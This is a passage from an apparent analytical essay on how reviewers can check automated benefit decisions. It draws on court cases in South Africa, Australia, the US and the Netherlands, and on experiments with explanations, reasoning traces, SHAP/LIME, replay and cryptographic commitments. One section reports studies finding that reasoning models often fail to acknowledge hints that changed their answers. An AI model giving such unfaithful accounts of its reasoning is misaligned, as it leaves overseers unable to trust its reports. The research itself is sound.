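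The challengers lost on some points. Judge Twala accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, and he allowed the agency to keep asking applicants how much money they had received, including gifts. He struck the word "not" from the rule on appeals, so that applicants may submit new evidence. The state had already conceded that its appeal process was too narrow, and the Treasury argued that a wider one would correct the automated checks' mistakes. Twala doubted this, because the delay before an appeal would harm people who needed the money for food.

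The state then sought leave to appeal against the whole judgment, according to a further ruling that March (Twala, 2025). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. SABC News' *IEJ says SRD grant income assessment is exclusionary* (2026) reports that counsel for the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two challengers, argued at the hearing that bank accounts alone cannot establish a person's income. The judges reserved their decision, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa’s R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*. No ruling had appeared by early October 2026.

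### Would access to the derivation have prevented these failures?

In Australia and Michigan, reviewers could have found the errors from payslips, without the derivation. Robodebt did damage partly because the department had stopped collecting payslips itself and left the job to people who might have thrown theirs away years before. The derivation would also have given reviewers a reason to doubt every other debt that the software had calculated from an average.

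The South African bank check is a harder case for advocates of access. If the appeal tribunal had received a perfect record showing deposits of R700, a limit of R624 and a refused application, its members would have understood the refusal but still had to uphold it, because the state's reading of the rules counted every deposit and the applicant could not submit a funeral bill. They needed a different definition of income and permission to hear new facts. A record might have been more useful for the database check. If it had shown that an applicant's supposed job came from two-year-old data, an official would have had a good reason to ask whether the job still existed.

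Stewart found a similar limit in the courts. In six of the lawsuits in that survey, people who sued online platforms had full access to the evidence about the algorithm. They lost all six because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Access to a derivation lets a person prove what happened, but the proof helps only if the law treats what happened as wrong. Judges can do more about this than benefits officials because they can sometimes change the rule. South Africa's High Court did so once it could see how the checks worked, and much of the information it needed was in the published regulations.

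Judge Twala concluded that the South African government kept using the bank check to reduce the number of recipients and save money. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, which is one of the parties to the case, told Daily Maverick that officials added the barriers after the Treasury had already fixed the budget. The state says the checks exist to stop people from receiving the grant in error. But if the judge was right, the wrongful refusals helped the government save money, and a clearer record of each one would have given the agency no reason to stop them.

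In several of these cases, people who understood the problem had already explained it to those in charge. Taylor and Carney did so in Australia and Palmen did in the Netherlands. The South African agency's own reports called the bank check a blunt instrument. More access would have increased the number of people who could raise the alarm, which is worth something, but the first few had been right and the agencies carried on. (Whether reviewers have the time and authority to act on what they find is a separate matter.)

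Some failures do not appear in a derivation. The Contrarian recalls Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana who lost her benefits in 2009 after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital. A record would have correctly shown a missed appointment. She won her appeal, but the decision came the day after she died. In South Africa, between 10% and 15% of the people the agency approved did not receive their money in a given month, though a reviewer who examined the approvals would have found nothing wrong with them.

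The best evidence for access to the derivation comes from the two care programmes, where reviewers had no record like a payslip to check the result against. A hearing officer could listen to Tammy Dobbs describe her day and still not know whether 32 hours was a mistake or a strict but lawful allocation. The coding errors in Arkansas and the discarded data in Idaho settled that question in a way that testimony about a person's needs could not, and they came out only because lawyers could examine the systems. Even then, the lawyers got access through litigation, after the cuts had taken effect, and needed experts to make use of it.

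## Do explanations help reviewers find errors?

Reviewers who see only a decision might find more errors if they also saw an explanation. A caseworker who can read why the software refused a claim should be able to accept sound reasons and reject bad ones. Researchers were testing this idea well before language models became common, mostly with scoring models and explanations that listed the facts that had most influenced the score.

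The early results were discouraging. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested people on three kinds of task with help from software that was about as accurate as they were. People and software together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the software's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Some earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but only when the software outperformed people. In that situation, persuading people to accept every output makes them more accurate but also stops them from catching errors.

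*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compiled 29 results from experiments of this kind. Eighteen concerned feature-importance explanations, which show how much each fact weighed in the output. In 17 of those, the person and the software together failed to beat whichever did better alone. In the eighteenth they succeeded, but so did people who saw only a recommendation and a confidence score. Five of the 29 results were clear successes for explanations, one in solving mazes and four in answering questions.

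### Explanations as a way to check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the output. Their main example is software that decides whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If the software only answers "yes", a person must either search the maze herself or trust the answer. If it also draws a route, she can check whether the line runs through a wall. This is faster than searching because she only has to follow one route, when she might otherwise have to explore every branch.

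An explanation that lets a person recognise correct outputs can be useful even when the software is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine software that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time alone. If the explanations let her recognise every correct output, she accepts those and solves the rest herself, so her accuracy rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. Someone who starts at 50% rises to 55%. Both can spot every wrong output, but they still have to find the right answer themselves.

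Most explanations don't let a reviewer verify the answer. Suppose that software classifies a hostile film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but the classification is wrong. Software can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, which may lead the reviewer to reject the answer. Occasionally an explanation exposes something absurd, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think this is rare. For many predictions about people, such as whether someone will commit another crime, no explanation could show today whether the prediction is correct.

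For the same reason, a reviewer can check the $214 award if a letter sets out the sum, but she can't check the fraud score of 0.73 from a note about what raised it. If she is told that the score is high mainly because of a recent change of address, she knows where to look, but nothing she learns about the address will show whether 0.73 is right.

Even in the maze task, a drawn route doesn't always let a person verify the software's answer. If the route runs through a wall, that route fails, but another might exist. If the software answers "no", it has no route to draw, and the person has to search the maze herself. Many denials present the same problem. When an agency refuses a claim because the file contains no proof of residence, the reviewer has to read the whole file to check. Fok and Weld also suspect that a route to one of three exits would not help a person decide which exit is nearest,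 because she would need the other two routes for comparison, though they did not test this. Similarly, a list of the deductions that the software applied doesn't show whether the household was entitled to another deduction.

They also question the usual way of grading people in experiments, which counts accepting a wrong output as a mistake. If the software is right 99.999% of the time and the person 60%, they argue, accepting its output is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. That is a fair way to judge the person, but a reviewer who always defers to more accurate software will never find an error. To find one, she needs evidence that a particular output is more likely than usual to be wrong, and an explanation is useful if it provides that evidence.

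The theory fits the 29 results well, but the fit may look stronger than it is because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. *From Text to Trust* (2025) is also a possible counter-example. It tested adaptive analysis by a language model and reports a significant fall in overreliance in one group of participants on predictions of income and reoffending, two tasks on which the earlier table records only failures. Reducing overreliance is a weaker result than outperforming both the person and the software working alone, so this finding does not refute the theory, but the design of an explanation may matter even where nobody can verify the answer.

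### Does the explanation have to be true?

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person verify the answer. If a route drawn through a maze reaches the exit, it doesn't matter whether the software found it that way. A complete printout of a large model's weights would be faithful but useless for checking one output. Fok and Weld limit this claim to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people audit or repair a system.

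This argument is persuasive when the question is whether the result is correct, but it fails when the question is whether the agency reached the result properly. For example, one household's $214 was correct only because a misread income and last year's deduction cancelled out. Suppose the letter had said, "Income of $1,377, less the standard deduction of $217, leaves $1,160." Those figures are right for the household, and a reviewer who checks the sum will rightly conclude that the award is correct. But the software never did that sum. If someone asks the reviewer whether the calculation followed the rules, she will wrongly answer yes, and the next household will get about $2 a month too little.

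An explanation of this kind could have hidden the problem in the Dutch childcare scores too. If officials had read that a family's score was high because its paperwork was incomplete, they could have confirmed the missing paperwork and never learned that nationality had also raised the score. An appeal officer who only has to settle the right amount for one family can manage with an unfaithful explanation that is easy to check. A court examining how the agency decided, or an auditor looking for a fault that affects thousands of people, cannot. (How far software's explanations match its actual computation is a separate question, and the answer differs between kinds of system.)

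### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out a reasoning trace, a passage of intermediate steps before the answer, which seems easier to check than other kinds of explanation. Palod and colleagues, whose answer-only group supplied the 47% and 39% in the earlier arithmetic, also tested whether traces help people judge the answer.

The researchers recruited high-school graduates online, 25 for each condition, and gave each person eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose problems that participants would struggle to solve. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly. Participants were paid a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answer. Other groups saw the full trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

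| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments correct | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

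(The paper calculates the acceptance rates in two ways, which is why the first row differs by about a point from the rates used earlier.)

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read a trace accepted many more of the right answers than the answer-only group and about the same share of the wrong ones, so they told the two apart somewhat better. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.2 for the answer-only group, 0.6 for the trace group and 0.5 for the for-and-against group. Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them is therefore stronger than their figures support.

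For a reviewer whose job is to find errors, though, the column of wrong answers matters most, and the traces made no difference there. In a batch of 1,000 decisions with 100 errors, a reviewer with these rates would catch 46 errors with or without the traces. The traces would reduce false alarms from 356 to 225, which would save work because someone has to re-examine each one. With arguments for and against, she would catch 53 errors and raise 291 false alarms. With a one-sided argument, she would catch 42 errors, fewer than with no explanation.

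None of these gaps is strong evidence. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, so a seven-point difference in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance. The rise from 60% to 75% in right answers accepted is more notable. Misplaced trust was only one percentage point lower with two-sided arguments than with traces.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written those afterwards, and for only 56.5% of the traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right in 56% of their judgments. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and were right 67% of the time. An agency that asks its caseworkers whether they like the explanations will therefore learn little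 about whether those caseworkers catch errors.

### What readers notice in a trace, and what they miss

A reviewer may also want to know where the reasoning went wrong, so that someone can fix it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, took problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly and planted a single error in some of the reasoning. They recruited 50 people in university classes, showed them the same problem in six formats, and asked them to point to any faulty step.

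With plain step-by-step traces, participants found the faulty step in 95.5% of the altered versions and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the sound ones. With direct answers, they located 60% of the errors and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the sound versions, although Lim and colleagues acknowledge that locating a faulty step is a poor test of a format that shows hardly any steps. With the most popular format, which stated a plan and then carried it out, participants located only 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the sound versions. With a format that split the problem into smaller questions, they located 90.5% of the errors but wrongly flagged 20.8% of the sound versions, the highest rate of any format.

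These percentages are shaky because, in this part of the experiment, each participant saw each format only once, in either its sound or its altered version. The gap between 7.7% and 20.8% may amount to about three people. Another experiment had results in the same direction. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had 80 people check four answers to maths problems, two of which were wrong. Some saw an ordinary trace, and others saw an elaborate version divided into steps, each with its own goal, premises and links to the steps it relied on. Readers of the elaborate version rated it easier to use and more useful, but they judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for readers of the ordinary trace, a difference that was not statistically significant. More tellingly, 24 of the 37 people with the elaborate version never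 recognised a mistake in either wrong answer, compared with 19 of the 43 with the ordinary one. The elaborate version was about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit from its layout.

A wrong statement in an explanation is also easier to find than a missing step. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one explanation of a model's moral judgment about a pictured situation. Some explanations contradicted themselves, some included invented details, and some skipped a step the conclusion needed. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the contradictory explanations and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those that skipped a step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. People who missed an error trusted the model nearly as much as people who had read a sound explanation.

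The missing $700 rent is an error of omission, and it is harder to spot than the errors in the experiment. Park and colleagues' readers could compare the explanation with the picture and the description, but a reviewer who reads "we allowed the standard deduction" without the case file has nothing to compare it with. If the mother never mentioned her rent, the omission won't be apparent from the file either. Omissions were also the most common fault in the unaltered explanations from six models that Park and colleagues examined. GPT-5.2, one of the six, classified the faults and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. Two people checked some of its classifications.

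Wording also affected how often readers reported errors. They reported one in 40.5% of explanations that used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", compared with 47.0% of neutrally worded ones and 50.4% of those with words like "perhaps". These averages seem to include explanations without errors, so some of the drop under confident wording may reflect fewer false alarms, but the effect was largest for omissions. Agencies tend to write decision letters in a confident tone, which is easy to change.

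### Evidence and opposing arguments

Links to sources seem to help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with responses from a fictitious model. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

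Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced reliance on wrong answers, even compared with no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so reviewers can't count on finding one. People who saw an explanation, sources or both were also more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. This is worrying in benefits work, where a reviewer may learn about the rent only because someone asks.

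In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated evidence from argument more directly. They built software that searches the web to check whether a chatbot's sentences are accurate. It rated 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the software was least confident, people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the software 60.5%. So the researchers let the software rate the other sentences and tried ten ways of helping people rate these.

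Search results and quotations on their own helped people when the software was right and didn't mislead them when it was wrong. When people also saw the software's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the software too much. Overall accuracy was 91.3% with this evidence alone and 89.3% with no help. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help did harm. The exam-problem experiment took about 20 minutes, while caseworkers review decisions for years, so short experiments may reveal little about how explanations affect caseworkers in the long run.

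In a benefits case, the payment slip is the equivalent of a quotation. A reviewer who sees "$1,377" next to an image of a slip for $1,277 can spot the mismatch without an explanation. This fits the verifiability theory well, since the slip helps her check the figure and the software's confidence does not.

When documents don't settle the matter, a reviewer may do better with arguments both for and against an output. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this format, which is also the closest to adjudication. In it, 450 people in Germany had to find illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and pick the provision of German law that each one broke. A third of them saw one provision highlighted with a short rationale, another third saw arguments for and against several provisions with none highlighted, and the rest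 worked unaided.

When the software favoured the wrong provision, 74.0% of the people who saw both sides chose the right one, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single recommendation. When the software was right, 82.0% of those who saw both sides chose correctly, compared with 86.7% of those who saw a single recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw both sides also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

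If these rates are exact, two-sided arguments produce fewer wrong results than a single recommendation only when the software errs more than about 14% of the time. In the batch of 1,000 decisions with 100 errors, people who saw both sides would correct 74 of the errors instead of 46, but they would also get 162 of the other 900 decisions wrong instead of 120. The total number of wrong results would be 188, against 174 with a single recommendation. An agency might still prefer two-sided arguments when the software errs less often than that, because one software fault can affect every similar household, whereas people's mistakes are more scattered.

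Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment does not isolate the effect of the arguments. Only one group saw the wrong provision highlighted, so some of the 28-point advantage may have come from concealing the software's choice. Reviewers of benefit decisions usually know what the software decided. Palod and colleagues' participants also knew the software's answer, and the two-sided format reduced their acceptance of wrong answers by only seven points. The advantage in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment also shrank when the software suggested a plainly irrelevant law, since most people caught that error without help. Seeing both sides did not improve the written reasons people gave for their choice, which matters to a tribunal that has to justify its decisions.

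### Would caseworkers do better?

The participants in these recent experiments were mostly students or people recruited online. The field studies of child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania and Colorado followed professionals, but their software gave no explanations. Fok and Weld's table includes results on detecting fraud and treating sepsis, which are closer to professional work, but the person and the software together did not outperform the better of the two working alone on either task. An agency would therefore still lack evidence on how trained adjudicators use explanations when they review real claims.

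A caseworker checking a simple benefit award knows the rules and can do the sum, so she resembles the participants who said they immediately knew the answer to an exam question. In that small group, no kind of explanation helped more than seeing the answer alone. When she checks a care plan of 32 hours a week, she is more like the participants who could not solve the problem, although a person's need for care, unlike an exam question, may not have a definite answer.

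The experiments probably overstate how well reviewers perform in other ways too. Half of the outputs in two of them were wrong, and participants could earn a bonus for good judgments. A caseworker who sees an error in one case out of ten, with a queue waiting, has less reason to read each explanation closely.

However, an experienced worker may well be better at catching omissions than the experiments suggest. She knows without any explanation that nearly every household pays something for housing, so she might notice that a list has no rent on it and call to ask about it.

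## What is the derivation of a decision made by rules, by a scoring model or by a language model?

An experienced caseworker may guess that a household pays rent, but she needs the derivation to learn whether the software counted the rent. If the software is a rule engine, she can usually follow its steps. If it is a scoring model, she can repeat the steps but may not understand them. If it is a language model, she may not be able to repeat or understand them with much confidence.

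### Rules

The derivation of a rule engine's decision is a list of the inputs, the rules it applied, the legal source of each rule and the value after each step. In the record of the $214 award, one line might be "standard deduction, $217, USDA table for fiscal 2027" and the next "net income, $1,160". Because the source is listed, a reviewer can see that a figure such as "$209, table for fiscal 2026" is out of date.

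The list should also include rules that the software considered but did not apply, with the reason for each, such as "Housing deduction: none, no housing costs on file".

The program's source code is a poor substitute for this list. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountable Algorithms* that even experts often struggle to tell from code what a program will do. The code contains every route a household could take through the rules, but a reviewer wants the one this household took. Publishing the rules also doesn't show a person whether the agency used them in her case.

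### Scores

Suppose that an agency selects benefit claims for fraud checks with this invented model:

- z = −2.0 + 0.8 × missed appointments + 0.5 × recent move
- score = 1/(1 + e^−z)

"Recent move" is 1 if the claimant moved recently and 0 if not. The second line converts z, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1. The agency flags claims that score 0.70 or more. A woman who has moved recently and missed three appointments gets z = −2.0 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Her score is 0.71, so the agency flags her claim.

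One of her absences was a hospital stay. If it isn't counted, she has two missed appointments, z is 0.1 and the score is 0.52, well below the threshold. A reviewer who sees only the score of 0.71 can't discover this, but one who also sees "missed appointments: 3" can check that number against the attendance log and the hospital's letter. The check reveals an error only if the agency's definition excuses hospital stays. If the definition counts every absence, 3 is accurate, and the reviewer has to challenge the definition, as the lawyers in South Africa did with the funeral money.

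The derivation of one score also doesn't show why a missed appointment should add 0.8. That weight came from past cases, and, as in Idaho, reviewers need the data used to build the model to check it.

Some models that learn from data are easy to follow. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, gives the example of a decision tree for loans, where a person can trace each branch from income and credit history to the result. Other models combine hundreds of inputs through thousands of trees or millions of weights. A computer can repeat that calculation exactly, given the same model version and inputs, but no line of the calculation would correspond to a reason such as "she missed too many appointments".

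Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, try to supply the reasons for a score from outside the model. LIME makes slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and fits a simple weighted formula to the scores. The formula approximates the model's behaviour near that case. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It divides the difference between the person's score and a baseline score among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the score when that input switches from its baseline value to the person's. For large models, SHAP usually has to estimate these averages because there are too many combinations of inputs to try.

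The invented model shows how these methods can disagree. The baseline is a claimant with no missed appointments and no move, who scores 0.12. The score being explained is 0.71, and SHAP attributes about 0.50 of the difference to the missed appointments and 0.09 to the move, so the appointments look more than five times as important. A LIME-style formula fitted to claimants with two, three or four missed appointments, with and without a move, gives about 0.17 for each missed appointment and 0.10 for the move, which makes the move look much more important than it does under SHAP.

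Changing the baseline has a larger effect. If the baseline is a claimant who also missed three appointments but has not moved, and who scores 0.60, the woman's extra 0.11 comes entirely from the move. One letter could therefore truthfully give her missed appointments as the reason for the flag, and another could give her change of address. Neither would mention that she would not have been flagged if she had missed one fewer appointment or had not moved.

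*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had met conflicting explanations from different methods in their daily work, and it found no principled way that they used to choose between them. An agency that can pick the method after seeing the results can also pick the least embarrassing explanation, so it should at least choose the method and the baseline in advance and state both.

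Douglas concludes that agencies should fully automate decisions only with models that people can interpret. The premise about LIME and SHAP is sound, but the conclusion leaves out that a reviewer who can't interpret a model can still check the facts that went into it and change them to see what happens to the score.

### Language models

A language model also turns inputs into an output through an enormous calculation, but an agency can store a good deal of what surrounds it:

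- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the whole prompt, including any standing instructions
- the documents that the software retrieved for the model to read
- each tool call, meaning a request to another program such as a calculator, and the reply
- the output, with any written reasoning that the supplier releases

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, recommends logging the model's states as it runs so that the run is easier to reproduce. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for a tamper-evident log that also links technical choices to the people who approved them. It acknowledges that such a log may be partial, because no single organisation controls a model's whole lifecycle. A benefits agency might hold the prompt while its contractor holds the tool logs and the developer holds the weights.

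Suppose a language model misreads $1,277 as $1,377 on the mother's payment slip, then sends that figure to a calculator as her income. The tool call contains "1,377 − 217", so a reviewer can check the subtraction exactly, but the stored text doesn't show how the model misread the slip.

A language model's written reasoning can fill this gap only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what influenced the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

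Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence 39.7% of the time for the lowest-scoring model and 89.9% for the highest. For one kind of hint, the average was 35.5%. A model's family and training predicted these rates better than its size did, so an agency can't assume that a bigger model will give a more faithful account.

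To see what this means for a reviewer, suppose that a caseworker's stray note, "this looks like fraud", changes 100 of a model's 1,000 recommendations. Suppose too that the reasoning never mentions the note when it had no effect. With the lowest of Young's rates, the reasoning mentions it in about 40 of the 100 cases. Of the 960 recommendations whose reasoning is silent about the note, 60 (6.3%) still resulted from it. With the highest rate, the figure is about 1.1%. Silence about the note is therefore some evidence that it didn't matter, and how much depends heavily on the model. (Young's models were answering exam questions, so the rates could be quite different for case files.)

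The reasoning is still worth storing. In a cruder count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but 28.6% of the final answers. An agency that keeps only the finished letter would lose most of these signs.

Other researchers have cut the written reasoning short or introduced mistakes into it, and the answer often stayed the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises these older tests and infers that the answer did not depend on the written steps. That is a fair reading of the cases where the answer stayed the same, but Young notes that in this kind of test, how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

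*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a serious objection to the hint tests. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and warns that a model may mention a hint that had no influence. For example, a hint might lead a model to look harder at one answer and find real reasons for it, and the final answer might then depend on those reasons. The paper tested three fairly small models, which may not represent the systems that agencies buy. Even if the objection is right, it would not reassure a reviewer much, because if the stray note made the model search for discrepancies, she would want to know about the note, however accurately the reasoning described the discrepancies.

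*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a language model's written reasoning to a person thinking out loud, which often gives some insight into how the person reached a conclusion. The paper also says that such reasoning often misrepresents what happened inside the model. Developers do not treat it as a complete record either, but a reviewer can reasonably use it to decide what to check.

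### Tracing and replay

A reviewer with access to the derivation can trace the output back to its inputs, replay the decision, run counterfactual tests, or check a certificate, which is evidence supplied with an answer that makes the answer quick to verify.

Tracing works best when the record goes back past the software's input to the original document. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes that, for every figure software reads from a page, the record should store its location, the exact text, the converted value, the conversion rule and the model version. If the stored text from the mother's slip is "1,377.00", the software misread the page. If the stored text is "1,277.00" and the converted value is 1,377, the conversion went wrong. These faults need different repairs, and a reviewer could not tell them apart from the final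 value alone.

Lonkar also proposes keeping consistency checks separate from the reading, so that a misreading isn't missed because the figures happen to add up. This is sensible, since the misread income and the outdated deduction together produced a correct $214. However, Lonkar reports no test of the design on real documents.

To replay a decision, an agency must still have the software that made it. A 2021 text of the Government of Canada's rules on automated decisions required departments to keep every released version of the proprietary components they used, and it reserved the government's right to test those versions for an audit. Without such terms, a supplier's update can make earlier decisions impossible to repeat.

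Some models change too quickly for this to be enough. Kroll and colleagues describe systems that learn from each decision, so a description of the model is out of date as soon as anyone discloses it. To replay a decision by one of these systems, the agency needs copies of both the model and the data from the moment of the decision. It needs the old data because a government database that wrongly listed someone as employed in March may be correct by June.

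Language models add another difficulty because they normally choose their words partly at random. Young set this randomness to zero and fixed the starting number, or seed, to make the results reproducible. An agency could do the same, and it could also keep its own copy of an open-weight model. If it doesn't, a reviewer may have to run the case many times and compare how often each result appears.

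When a replay gives a different result, something that affected the decision is missing from the record or recorded incorrectly. Knowing this is useful even before anyone finds the specific error or omission.

### Counterfactual tests

A reviewer can run a counterfactual test without understanding the model. When she enters two missed appointments instead of three, the score falls to 0.52 and the flag disappears. Young established the hints' influence similarly, from changes in the answers, and the reviewer can test the stray note's influence by deleting it and running the case again. With a language model, she would need repeated runs because a single pair could easily mislead her. If the model recommends an investigation in nine runs out of ten with the note and three out of ten without it, the note probably matters.

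Changing one input at a time can also mislead a reviewer. For example, a man with four missed appointments and a recent move might score 0.85, when he missed one of the appointments because he was in hospital and the move was recorded by mistake. Correcting only the appointment lowers his score to 0.71, and correcting only the move lowers it to 0.77, both still above the threshold. The reviewer might conclude that neither mistake mattered, but correcting both lowers the score to 0.60, and he is no longer flagged.

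The inputs may also overlap in meaning. Even if changing "nationality" doesn't change a score, the model could still be using language or place of birth as a stand-in for it.

Kroll and colleagues call testing from outside the least powerful way to understand a system. They cite a study of online advertising in which changing the user's gender changed the job advertisements that appeared. The researchers could not identify the mechanism or say whether the result would hold beyond their data. People who can see the design can test it in small pieces and search for faults deliberately. This criticism matters most to an auditor who has to repair the system. The woman with the hospital stay needs to know only that the correct number of absences removes her flag, which one test can show.

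Stewart wants affected people to have a right to run such tests before they go to court, and argues that this would not require an organisation to disclose the inside of its model. That is mostly true for a large model, but three tests would reveal all three numbers in the invented model's formula: one for a claimant with neither factor, one for a claimant with only one missed appointment and one for a claimant with only a move. A fraudster could then calculate exactly how many appointments to miss. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives handle the tests for high-risk systems, which would help here. An agency could also let people test corrections to their own records but not invented cases.

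### Certificates and proofs

A short supporting passage is a certificate for an answer drawn from a long document, just as the drawn route was for the maze. Language models will supply such a passage if asked, but Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, found that the passages were often inadequate. They gave a model each passage without the rest of the document and asked the same question again. With passages chosen by three older models, the model gave the original answer in only 65%, 74% and 53% of cases.

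The researchers work with journalists who are extracting officers' names from more than 1.5 million pages of police records, which they could hardly reread in full. To make the answers easier to check, the researchers search for a passage that reproduces the answer and from which no sentence can be removed without changing the answer. The obvious method is to delete one sentence at a time and ask the question again, but on one set of documents this took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original question. Their faster method, BLIP, costs about the same as the original question, and its passages always reproduce the answer.

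An answer may be wrong even if the model reproduces it from the passage alone. The model could misread the same sentence twice, or a sentence on another page, saying that the son has moved out, could contradict the first without appearing in the certificate. The method is also unlikely to help when the answer is no. A model that finds no rent in the file would probably find none on a blank page either, so the shortest certificate would be empty.

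A stricter kind of certificate is a mathematical proof that an agency followed a stated procedure. Kroll and colleagues want agencies to be able to prove what they call procedural regularity, which means that an agency announced a set of rules and applied them consistently in every case. One tool is a cryptographic commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope:

1. Before any claims arrive, the agency computes a short code from its complete decision rule and publishes the code, which doesn't reveal the rule.
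2. The agency decides the claims.
3. If a court later orders disclosure, the agency hands over the rule with a key, and anyone can check that they match the published code.

The agency can't replace a discriminatory rule with a harmless one after a complaint, because the harmless rule would not match the one it committed to. The agency can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular output follows from the committed rule and inputs without revealing the rule or the inputs. This suits fraud selection, where publishing the rule would help people evade it. Related techniques can prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input, though Kroll and colleagues warn that complete proofs are expensive.

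These proofs would address the suspicion that an official singled someone out, but they don't show whether the rule is lawful or sensible. Robodebt could have passed such a test if officials had committed to income averaging in advance and applied it to everyone. A proof also doesn't check the inputs, so it could confirm that an income of $1,377 leads to $214 even though the mother was earning $1,277.

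### Recording the whole process

The record of a single decision will not contain the legal advice that came before Robodebt or the data that Idaho's designers threw away. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, therefore propose keeping records of the whole process, from the decision to buy a system to the consequences of its outputs. Their framework has four stages and 12 steps. Several failures in Australia, Idaho, Pennsylvania and the Netherlands show what records from each stage might have exposed.

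| Stage | Steps | A fault that its records could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Lawyers had advised that income averaging did not fit the legislation |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Designers had discarded about two-thirds of the cases behind the care formula |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Database queries returned zeros, so workers saw the wrong risk scores |
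| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Parents who asked for their files received blacked-out pages |

The idea comes from judicial review in England. A judge can ask whether a public body considered irrelevant facts by looking at which inputs the designers chose and what data they used, without understanding the model's weights. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens at the "use" step, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. In Pennsylvania, the specification would have described the scores workers should have seen, and only the log of real queries would have contained the zeros.

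They think that information should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the person who will use it. They do not recommend recording everything, and they point out that an organisation can hide a problem in a huge number of documents. Detailed records also create privacy risks. For instance, the agency has to store a record of the woman's hospital stay to excuse her absence.

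Access to the whole process is mostly useful to courts and auditors. A caseworker with 40 files to finish will not read procurement papers, but she would benefit if an auditor read them and got the model corrected. Cobbe and colleagues also admit that good records will not settle questions about power or produce accountability where nobody can impose consequences.

### A minimal derivation record

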